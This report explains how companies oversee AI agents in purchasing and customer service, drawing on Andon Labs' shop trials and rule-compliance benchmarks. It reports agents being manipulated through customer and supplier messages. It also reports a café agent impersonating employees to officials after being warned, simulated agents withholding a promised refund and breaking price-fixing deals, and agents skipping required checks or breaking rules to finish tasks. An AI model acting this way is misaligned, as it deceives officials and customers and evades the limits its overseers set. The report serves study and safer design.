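# Oversight of AI agents in ordering, supply and customer service

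## What the agents do and how an error reaches a customer

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. Retailers, manufacturers and freight companies now give agents work that buyers, clerks and call-centre staff used to do, such as ordering from suppliers, quoting prices, telling customers when a parcel will arrive and paying refunds. In a few trials, agents have run whole shops. Oversight is what a company does to keep agents' mistakes rare, small and repairable, including limiting what an agent may spend and deciding who pays when it gets something wrong.

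Older software in the same departments mostly gave advice, such as suggesting a purchase order. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) describes a move from advisory systems to execution systems. An agent that places the order itself commits the company's money, because a purchase order (a buyer's formal order to a supplier) usually becomes binding once the supplier accepts it. Refunds and delivery dates given to customers in writing are also hard to take back.

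### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up an order or move money. A company turns it into an agent by adding ordinary software around it. This software holds the standing instructions, which describe the agent's job and the company rules it must follow, such as the conditions for a refund. It also connects the model to tools, which are other systems the agent can use. Finally, it serves as the agent's memory, because the model retains nothing between calls and the software has to supply the earlier steps each time.

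The work then runs in a loop. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The software sends the model the instructions, her message and a list of tools. The model produces a tool call, which is a request for another system to do something, in this case for the order database to return her latest order. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The model then produces its next request, perhaps for the refund conditions, and after that a request for the payment system to return $60. Once the payment has gone through, the model writes a reply to the customer and the loop ends. The model only produces the text of the refund request, and the payment system carries it out, so a company can place a check between the two.

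A person using an ordinary chat model writes the prompt, reads the answer and decides what to do next. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as software that manages this whole cycle without a person at each step. The cycle can be short, as at C.H. Robinson, a large American logistics company, where the quoting agent queries a pricing engine and sends the resulting price to the customer (FreightWaves, *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*). Tools also widen what an agent can do, and one C.H. Robinson agent can search a database of freight classes for information a person would otherwise have had to find (Transport Topics, *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle*).

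A scripted chatbot, by contrast, matches the customer's words or clicks to a branch in a tree, and each branch ends in a reply that someone wrote beforehand. It may not help the customer, but it cannot invent a refund rule. Fixed reorder software is just as predictable. It orders more when stock falls below a threshold, and a person sets both that threshold and the lead time, which is the time between placing an order with a supplier and receiving the goods. Neither system can interpret a supplier's email. An agent is useful largely because it can, but it can also misread the email and enter the mistake in the company's records without anyone typing it.

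### The two chains of work

On the supply side of the large supermarkets that Bandara and colleagues describe, managers first forecast demand from weekly or monthly sales data. Procurement staff work out how much to order from the forecast, the stock, the lead time and the supplier's minimum order, and a manager approves the purchase orders. Staff then contact suppliers by email, phone or web portal to confirm that the goods are available and agree on delivery times. When the goods arrive, the warehouse records the receipt. The supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts department compares it with the order and the receipt before paying.

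The customer's side has fewer steps: an order, a promised delivery date, and sometimes a question or a refund. Walmart's *Retail, Rewired* (2025) gives the example of a customer who phones for help after receiving the wrong shoe size. Before a human associate picks up, an AI assistant has verified her account, retrieved her recent orders and flagged the likely problem. The associate still talks to her, while the software guides him through the steps and fills in the forms. Walmart describes many of its assistive tools as "on a clear path toward greater autonomy".

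The two chains share the company's records. Purchasing enters what is in stock and when more will arrive, and customer service uses those entries to answer questions.

The amount of human oversight varies. With a "human in the loop", a person must approve an action before it happens. With a "human on the loop", the action goes ahead unless the person watching steps in. Walmart (2025) describes an inventory system that detects uneven stock and automatically redirects goods to where shops need them, which seems closer to having a human on the loop.

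Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) uses "on the loop" more loosely, for a design in which planners still approve the decisions. The agents look for problems by monitoring the data continuously, whereas planners run conventional tools weekly, monthly or quarterly. In its case study, orders in one region were running more than 5% above plan five days into a month. The agents projected a stockout within 14 days and recommended moving 1,000 units from another warehouse, but left the approval to the planners. Under the stricter definition, this is a human in the loop, so a company's label for its system does not reliably show whether anyone approves the orders.

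### A supermarket design up close

Flowr is a proof of concept that Bandara and colleagues built with a large supermarket chain. Its six agents forecast demand, monitor stock, draft purchase orders, deal with suppliers, plan deliveries to the shops and raise alerts. The design covers only the supply side and has no customer-service agent.

The published instructions for the ordering agent show what "instructions" means in practice. The agent receives stock levels, a seven-day forecast, budget limits and a supplier catalogue with prices, lead times and reliability scores. For each product it calculates

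order quantity = forecast demand × (lead time + safety buffer) − current stock

and then ranks the possible suppliers, with a weight of 40% on reliability, 35% on price and 25% on lead time. It must mark a product for human review if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier scores above 0.80 for reliability, or if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average. In a sample run from March 2026 the agent drafted orders worth $30,203 and marked two products. One was avocados, because a promotion had pushed demand 52% above average. The other was basmati rice, where the usual supplier's reliability score stood at 0.71 and the alternative cost 10.9% more.

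A supply chain manager is supposed to approve the draft orders, marked or not, but it is less clear when. In one passage, Bandara and colleagues write that no supplier order is confirmed without explicit human validation. In another, the drafts go to the supplier agent for transmission and "simultaneously" to the manager for approval. Taken literally, the second arrangement would let a supplier receive an order, and perhaps accept it, before the manager has looked at it. Anyone copying the design would have to decide whether approval or transmission comes first.

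Managers with purchasing experience rated the draft orders 4.7 out of 5. The paper does not report the number of raters or an error rate, and it evaluates only two of the six agents. The rating is decent evidence that experienced buyers found the drafts usable, but it does not show how often they would miss a bad order.

### How far companies use them

The available figures come from the companies themselves and mostly measure speed and volume. In 2025 C.H. Robinson counted just over 30 agents, which had completed more than 3 million tasks. In March 2026 it reported that it was using "hundreds" of connected agents, which delivered price quotes in 32 seconds and processed orders in 90 (C.H. Robinson, 2026). By June 2026 its chief executive was claiming that an agent answered every customer request for a quote, whereas staff had answered about 60%, according to Fortune's *AI is handling 100%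 of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026).

Some of this work depends on reading other people's messages. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* (2025) lists extracting orders from emails among the tasks of C.H. Robinson's agents. The company also has an ocean freight agent that checks port terminals' websites daily and monitors emails for notices of fee changes.

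Walmart's best-known figure is that about half of its app's users have interacted with Sparky, its shopping assistant. Retail Dive reports that the company gave this figure to investors, on a call that Modern Retail's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others* (2026) dates to 19 February 2026. Sparky helps people find products, so the figure shows how many shoppers an agent can reach, but not how many refunds or supplier orders agents handle. None of these figures, from either company, is an error rate.

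### An invented retailer

Real error costs are hard to find, so the worked examples use an invented retailer. All its numbers are assumptions, chosen as round figures to keep the arithmetic simple. Its agents handle customer cases, refunds and purchase orders. A reviewer is a person who approves, changes or rejects what an agent proposes, and costs $40 an hour.

| | Customer cases | Refunds | Purchase orders |
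|---|---|---|---|
| Number a day | 1,000 | 300 | 50 |
| Average value | no price set | $60 | $8,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Errors a day | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Loss per error | no price set | $60 | $2,400 |
| Average loss a day | no price set | $360 | $1,200 |
| Time to review one | no time set | 5 minutes ($3.33) | 15 minutes ($10) |

The refund loss assumes that the retailer never gets the money back. A wrong purchase order loses 30% of its value, or $2,400 on an $8,000 order. Wrong orders happen once every two days, compared with six wrong refunds a day, but they cost more than three times as much in total. These figures don't include losses from the ten wrong answers a day, though some will lose the retailer a customer and others will lead to a refund.

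### One wrong number

For example, a supplier emails the company that the lead time for a kettle is now 41 days, but the agent that handles the email records 14 days.

Suppose the retailer sells 20 of these kettles a day and, for simplicity, holds no safety buffer. Under Flowr's formula, the ordering agent waits until stock falls to 20 × 14 = 280 kettles to order more. With the right lead time, it would have ordered at 20 × 41 = 820 kettles, 27 days earlier. The late order goes out on a Wednesday. Two weeks later, the last kettle leaves the warehouse, and the company's records show a new delivery due that day.

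A customer asks when she can get a kettle. The customer-service agent looks up the record, adds two days for shipping and promises Friday. But the kettles will reach the warehouse 27 days after that Wednesday, so hers will arrive 27 days late. Until someone corrects the record, other customers who ask may also get wrong dates. The table's 1% is an average, but a single bad entry can produce a batch of wrong answers. A five-day buffer would have shortened the gap to 22 days and given staff five days to notice the missing delivery before the shelf was empty.

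This error is hard to catch because every later step is correct, given the record. The ordering agent's arithmetic is right. The promise of Friday agrees with the stock system, so comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong. A manager who approved the purchase order would have seen a sensible quantity and a plausible delivery date. Flowr's three triggers for human review would also have missed the error, because none of them tests the lead time. The mistake might even have won the supplier the order, because a short lead time improves its place in Flowr's ranking. There are better chances to catch the error when the agent turns the email into a number and when the supplier confirms the order, provided that the confirmation gives a delivery date and somebody compares that date with the record.

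### Six kinds of error

Agents' mistakes can be sorted into six kinds, and the kettle example involves three of them. Recording a lead time of 14 days instead of 41 is a wrong action, because the agent was allowed to update the lead time but entered the wrong value. Refunding the wrong order is also a wrong action. Failing to send the reorder 27 days earlier, when it was due, is an omitted action, as is failing to check a customer's identity before paying a refund. The Friday date is a false statement, even though the agent copied it correctly from the record. Each kind describes what went wrong at a given step, and one cause can lead to several kinds of error.

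An action beyond an agent's authority is a different problem, because the action itself may be sensible. Zhang gives a hypothetical case in which a system buys a commodity during a price spike, at a price slightly above historical levels but within its programmed tolerance. The invoices differ from the expected cost by 12%. The supplier insists that the order was valid, but the buyer's procurement team disputes that the system had authority to buy at that price. Zhang is concerned that smaller suppliers may bear the cost of such disputes, for example through delayed payment, because the buyer never specified what its system was allowed to do.

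Outsiders can manipulate an agent because its instructions and the messages it handles both reach the model as text. A customer might write that a manager has already approved her refund, or a supplier's email might contain a sentence that looks like an order from head office. If the agent acts on such a message, the resulting payment may look like any other mistake, but the sender caused it deliberately and can try again.

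The remaining kind of error, inconsistency between runs, can't be detected from any single case. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same request can lead to different results. Two customers may report identical broken kettles on the same morning, and one gets a refund while the other gets an apology. In purchasing, the same variation can make order quantities swing even when demand is steady.

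## What happened when agents ran real shops

Since 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has put them in charge of small real businesses, including office vending machines, a gift shop and a café. In each, one agent system buys stock, sets prices and deals with customers. The businesses are tiny, but Andon Labs and its partners have described many of the mistakes in detail, while the figures from C.H. Robinson and Walmart include no such detail.

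### An office fridge

The earliest trial, *Project Vend*, ran for about a month in spring 2025 in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. It was told to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, chat with customers over Slack (a workplace messaging service) and change the checkout prices. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge, and the company played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Anthropic describes no step at which a person had to approve a price or a discount.

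The shop lost money. After an employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also persuaded the agent to give them discount codes, then used the codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

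The agent also passed up an easy profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an invented account on the payment app Venmo. On 1 April it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never established what caused this.

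Most of the losses came from wrong actions that were within the agent's authority, since it was free to set prices. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to agree to customers' requests. It also blames a lack of suitable tools, which was easier to fix.

### New tools and an agent as boss

For the next phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed several things at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), revised instructions and better tools. The stock system now always showed the agent what it had paid for each item. The agent could also use a browser to compare suppliers' prices and delivery times, a database to keep track of customers and orders, and payment links to collect money before ordering.

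The new instructions also made the agent check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Previously it had tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes and compares it to bureaucracy, where checklists help staff avoid mistakes that others have already made. An agent may need a checklist even more than a clerk does, because its model has no memory of its own.

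Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business spread to New York and London. The agent still had to consult a person before every purchase because it had no access to a payment screen. Anthropic does not report how often that person refused, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agent and how much from the human check.

Anthropic also added a supervising agent, called the CEO, to set sales targets and stop the giveaways. The CEO agent required its approval for every financial decision and said nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and half as many items were given away. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. The CEO agent refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about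 eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of the CEO agent.

The figures are counts rather than shares of sales, and the business was growing, so higher sales may explain some of the extra refunds. The CEO agent may not have caused the fall in discounts, since Anthropic had also improved the instructions and its employees were getting tired of haggling.

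Anthropic thinks the supervisor failed because it ran on the same model as the shop agent and shared many of its blind spots. A plea that worked on one would often have worked on the other. The research rule probably helped because it brought in facts from outside the model, such as an item's cost and delivery date. The two agents' handling of an onion deal fits this explanation. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and the CEO agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent objected. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

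A supervisor's refusals help only if it refuses the right requests. The invented retailer pays 300 refunds a day, 6 of them wrongly. A supervising agent that refused one request in nine, roughly the CEO agent's rate, would refuse about 33 a day. If it chose no better than chance, it would stop fewer than one wrong refund a day, saving about $40, and turn away more than 30 customers who were owed money.

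### A newsroom tries to break it

Anthropic then gave the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested the setups from both phases in an office that Anthropic did not control. The agent ordered stock, set prices and had to make a profit, and people quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). It started with $1,000 and had a CEO agent above it. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

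The reporters were trying to make the agent fail, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat ordinary customers and better evidence of how it responds to manipulation. A large retailer will have some customers who try the same tricks, and a trick that works once can spread to other customers.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These details come from *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. Luna's only goal was to make a profit. It found painters and contractors, chose the stock and interviewed applicants for the jobs it could not do, such as opening the doors and filling the shelves. Customers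 pick up a telephone to ask it for prices.

An AI agent running a shop in San Francisco kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and then listed them as merchandise. About two weeks after the shop opened, the agent muddled the staff rota so badly that the shop had to close for three days. It had also scheduled too few staff at weekends but changed this after discussing it with the team, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing a Bloomberg report.

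In August the shop made headlines because its agent had "fired" an employee, though the agent only recommended the dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had written attendance rules months earlier and then lost track of them. When the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, the agent gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not the agent, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so a mistake in the rota should not cost anyone their wages.

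Accounts differ on how much of the work people do. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, claims that the agent makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it is stuck. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, wrote in September that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores the agent's requests to look for something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. A log that separated the agent's decisions from everyone else's would resolve the disagreement.

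By late April the shop had lost $13,000. Observer reports that the agent later put the shop's monthly costs at about $14,300 and its monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, which implies a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. In September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, roughly what five months of losses at that rate would leave. SFGate also reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

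### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also opened in April 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. It had a budget of just over $21,000. The company told Mona to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). Baristas make the coffee, and the agent handles nearly everything else, from permits to bread orders.

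The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for this tiny café. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the fresh tomatoes for the sandwiches kept spoiling, the agent bought 22.5 kg of canned ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

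The agent also mistimed its orders. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which draws on the same account, reports that the agent missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off. In one 48-hour period, the agent sent ten separate orders to the same supplier and wasted $106 on delivery fees.

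Andon Labs blames the ordering problems on the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, according to BNT News' *Изкуствен интелект управлява изцяло кафене в Стокхолм*. Once an earlier order drops out of that text, the model has no record that napkins are already on the way. This would explain duplicate orders, but probably not the problem with the eggs.

The agent could not use BankID, Sweden's digital identity system, which many Swedish firms require, so it chose suppliers that let it sign up without it. It signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. People stepped in when BankID was unavoidable, as with tax filings.

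The agent's dealings with the authorities were worse. When it applied for permission to put tables outside, it sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen. It also used an Andon Labs employee's name when it wrote to officials about an alcohol licence, apparently because it expected them to take a person more seriously. After a warning it promised to stop, but it soon sent another message in a different employee's name.

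The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. The novelty probably helped. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. By May less than $5,000 of the budget remained, although much of the spending was on one-off setup costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

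### Simulated shops

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a vending business for one simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, and the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Unlike a café, a simulation can give different models the same conditions.

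The sums have grown. Claude Opus 4.6 finished a year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a contest with two other models, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two results are not directly comparable because the models in the contest competed for customers and could email each other.

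Agents that earned more did not necessarily behave better. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then withheld it to save money. The first office agent had made the opposite mistake. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made price-fixing agreements with its rivals and broke 11 of them. A company that judged its agent by profit alone would have counted both agents as successes.

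### How much weight the trials can bear

Each case is a single shop, with no matching shop run by a human manager for comparison. A new gift shop paying $7,500 a month in rent might well lose money under a human manager too, so the losses alone are weak evidence about the agents. Errors such as ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove are better evidence, because a human manager would be unlikely to make them.

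The customers were unusual. Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking the agent, and some visitors to Andon Market came because they had heard about the AI. The market's store lead told Axios that the staff were "not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup behind it.

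Andon Labs benefits from publicity. Its main business is safety testing for the AI companies whose models it puts in charge of shops, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and it now also offers a platform on which other people can hand a business to agents. Amusing mistakes attract more attention than correct orders, so the published errors are good evidence of what can go wrong but don't reliably show how often it does.

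Anthropic has also replaced Sonnet 3.7 several times. The improvement between the two office phases could have come from the newer models, the tools, the instructions or the customers' fatigue. Newer models may well lose track of fewer orders, but the simulations suggest that they can still treat customers and suppliers badly, in ways that are harder to see in the accounts.

### Which errors a simple limit would have stopped

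Ordinary software could have prevented many of the mistakes, because each rule in the table only compares a proposed action with a fixed number, list or record.

| Error | Rule that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Tungsten cubes sold at a loss | No price below the purchase cost |
| Free goods and repeated discounts | A cap on the total discount per sale |
| Payments to an invented account | Payment details come only from a fixed record |
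| 1,000 seat covers, 6,000 napkins | A maximum quantity for each product |
| A games console and a live fish | A list of product types the agent may buy |
| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | One order per supplier per day |
| A three-year electricity contract | A person signs any contract longer than a month |

Such rules have to be built into the payment and ordering systems. The CEO agent's 50% minimum margin was only a sentence in a message, and nothing at the checkout enforced it. Rules also block some profitable sales. A strict product list would have ruled out tungsten cubes, some of which the office shop eventually sold at a profit in its second phase.

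A limit doesn't prevent failures to act, as when the café missed wholesaler deadlines or Andon Market's agent stopped applying attendance rules. A timed reminder might have caught both problems, and a check that someone was on duty for every opening hour could have kept the San Francisco shop open.

Other errors could be recognized only by someone who understood the situation. The onion contract was illegal, but at $260 it fell below any sensible spending limit. An order for 120 eggs would be ordinary in a café with a stove. Software can make the agent send every email from its own address, but it is harder to stop the agent from claiming to be a colleague in the text of a message. Whether to dismiss an employee who is often late also depends on more than a count of late shifts. People noticed the problems with the onion contract and the eggs because they knew the law or the kitchen. They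 stopped the contract in time, but the baristas could object to the eggs only after the agent had ordered them.

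## How often customer-service agents break company rules

The shop trials give no error rate, because every conversation was different and nobody had written down the right answers beforehand. Researchers measure error rates by giving many agents the same invented cases and checking each agent's actions against an answer key.

### A simulated customer and an answer key

Much of this research uses tau-bench or a test modelled on it. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released tau-bench in June 2024. The original had 165 tasks, 115 for a retailer and 50 for an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

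In each task, a second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has the written company rules, a set of tools and a database of invented orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on a kettle she bought 45 days ago and the rules allow refunds for only 30 days, the correct database contains no refund, and an agent that issues one fails.

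Comparing databases is easy and requires little judgment, but a wrong answer key can cause a good agent to fail. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page at Princeton, reports faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous descriptions. Its 2025 successor, tau2-bench, added a telecoms company whose simulated customers can also use tools. In March 2026, tau3-bench corrected many tasks and added a bank. According to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), tau3-bench has 375 tasks.

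Scores vary widely with the kind of work. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of ordinary service tasks. Voice agents completed 26–38% when Sierra added background noise and interruptions. They often failed because they misheard a name or email address and could not verify the customer. In the banking tasks, agents have to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2, then the best model, completed about 25% of these tasks, and about 40% when Sierra gave it the right documents, so searching is only part of the difficulty. By May 2026, the best score on the banking tasks had risen to 37.4%.

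Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Near-Miss* that rule violations account for about a quarter of failures in the airline tasks. An agent can also fail without breaking a rule, for example by changing the wrong booking or refusing something the rules allow.

### Eight attempts at the same task

A single score does not show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. To measure this consistency, tau-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k equals p^k. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of success per attempt has a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts (0.9^8).

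If eight customers report the same broken kettle to such an agent, it handles 7.2 of the cases correctly on average, but there is a 57% chance that it mishandles at least one.

Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, which makes pass^k higher than the average success rate raised to the power k. All three test sets below have an average success rate of 90%.

| Tasks in the test | Average success | pass^8 |
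|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Nine in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, raising the success rates to the eighth power reduces 0.8 to 0.17 but leaves 1 unchanged, so their average is 0.58. Any mix of success rates has a similar effect, because p^k curves upwards. The two calculations agree only when every task is equally hard.

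Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), who work at Salesforce, a seller of customer-relationship software, tested AI agents on 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. The leading model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed an average of 85.5% of the tasks over three rounds. If its failures were independent from round to round, it would have completed about 62.6% of the tasks in all three, but it completed 78.2%. Its failures therefore cluster on certain tasks, which a company could identify and give to people. Other failures are less consistent. The model completed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks switched between success and failure.

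### Reliability beyond the average

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering, where acceptable average performance is not enough. Their twelve measures cover four areas: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how often an agent breaks set limits and how much harm results. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 tau-bench airline tasks with no known faults and on GAIA, a test of general research tasks.

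Each model attempted each task five times. To score the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successes p for each task, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, because the score measures repeatability rather than skill. Four successes in five attempts give (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

To test robustness, the team reworded the instructions, renamed data fields and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and compared its answer with its results. An agent that reports 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. A language model checked the airline conversations for four kinds of violation: unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the rules.

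Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their chances of success more accurately. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency between runs improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded their instructions.

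The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in word choice wherever the provider allowed it. The remaining differences between runs may come from causes such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers, so a company probably can't remove inconsistency by changing one setting. The sample of 26 airline tasks was small, and the team tried only one way of connecting the models to the tools. The evidence that newer models have improved unevenly is stronger than the evidence for any single model's score.

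### A correct result from a broken procedure

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and says she booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date, even though someone who had booked last week could have written the same message. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct and the agent passes the test. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near miss because the agent skipped a required step but the outcome happened to be right.

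The researchers looked for near misses, in which an agent reaches the right result but skips a required check. They used software that turns written rules into code, which companies can also use to block actions. For each tool call that changed data, the code showed which lookups the rules required, and the researchers checked whether the agent had already made them or found the same information another way. Six models attempted 50 corrected airline tasks four times each. Near misses occurred in 8–17% of the runs in which an agent changed data. Most often, the agent had moved a passenger to another flight without checking that flight's status.

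The detection seems sound, since it agreed fully with one researcher's labels on about 400 runs. But it depends on good code. When a different model wrote the code to search for earlier lookups, most of the near misses the code flagged were false alarms.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts single tool calls instead of whole runs. In a plain agent's successful runs, 25.4% of the calls that changed data in the airline tasks lacked a required check, as did 47.6% in the retail tasks. Some skipped steps are more serious than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports 11 cases in which an agent earned a perfect score without using a required calculator tool. In one, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 itself, which is far less serious than skipping an identity check.

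In regulated work, a company may owe the customer a particular procedure. An American bank that requires written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so and give her the address to send it to. An agent that skips this notice can still file the same dispute as one that gives it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes by breaking rules.

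Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. They linked each legal requirement to the evidence that a conversation should contain. Code checked things such as the order of steps, and a language model judged the wording, including whether the agent had made misleading promises. The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they reached it and followed the whole procedure in only 13.8% of all runs. The best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 21.7% of its runs.

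This gap may overstate the problem, because a single missed step fails a run, however minor it is. Of the 466 runs that reached the right result but failed on procedure, 329 failed only on the language-model judge's verdict. An expert agreed with about 95% of the judge's failing verdicts in a sample of 120 runs, but the developers had used that same sample to tune the judge. Ordinary code found violations in 137 of the 582 runs with right results, or 24%. That figure is safer to quote than the 80% from the full grading.

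CRM-Agent-Bench checks the agent's reply, its actions and the final records, and counts a task as a success only if every applicable check passes. In one run the reply and the sequence of actions looked right, but doubled loyalty points showed that the agent had put a $15.50 purchase through twice. For four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined, grading only the reply would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points.

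Across sixteen systems, success ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. On the 165 tasks with an explicit prohibition, agents respected it in 91.2% of runs but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. They did something forbidden in about 9% of these runs, and more often respected the prohibition but failed in some other way. The 91.2% may overstate how well agents follow rules, because an agent that does nothing also counts as respecting the prohibition.

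### Breaking a rule to finish the task

Companies often tell agents to keep going until a job is done. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent can finish only by breaking a rule. They built seven fictional organizations, including a retailer, with staff directories, internal documents and work tools. In one scenario, a payment needs two signatures but has only one. The approvers are away, so the agent should do what it can, then stop and report back.

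Each of the 97 scenarios had two versions, one with the rule in an internal document and one with the same rule in the user's instructions. Twelve open models, which others can download and run, attempted both. In some runs, the software also told the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the rule stood | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
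|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

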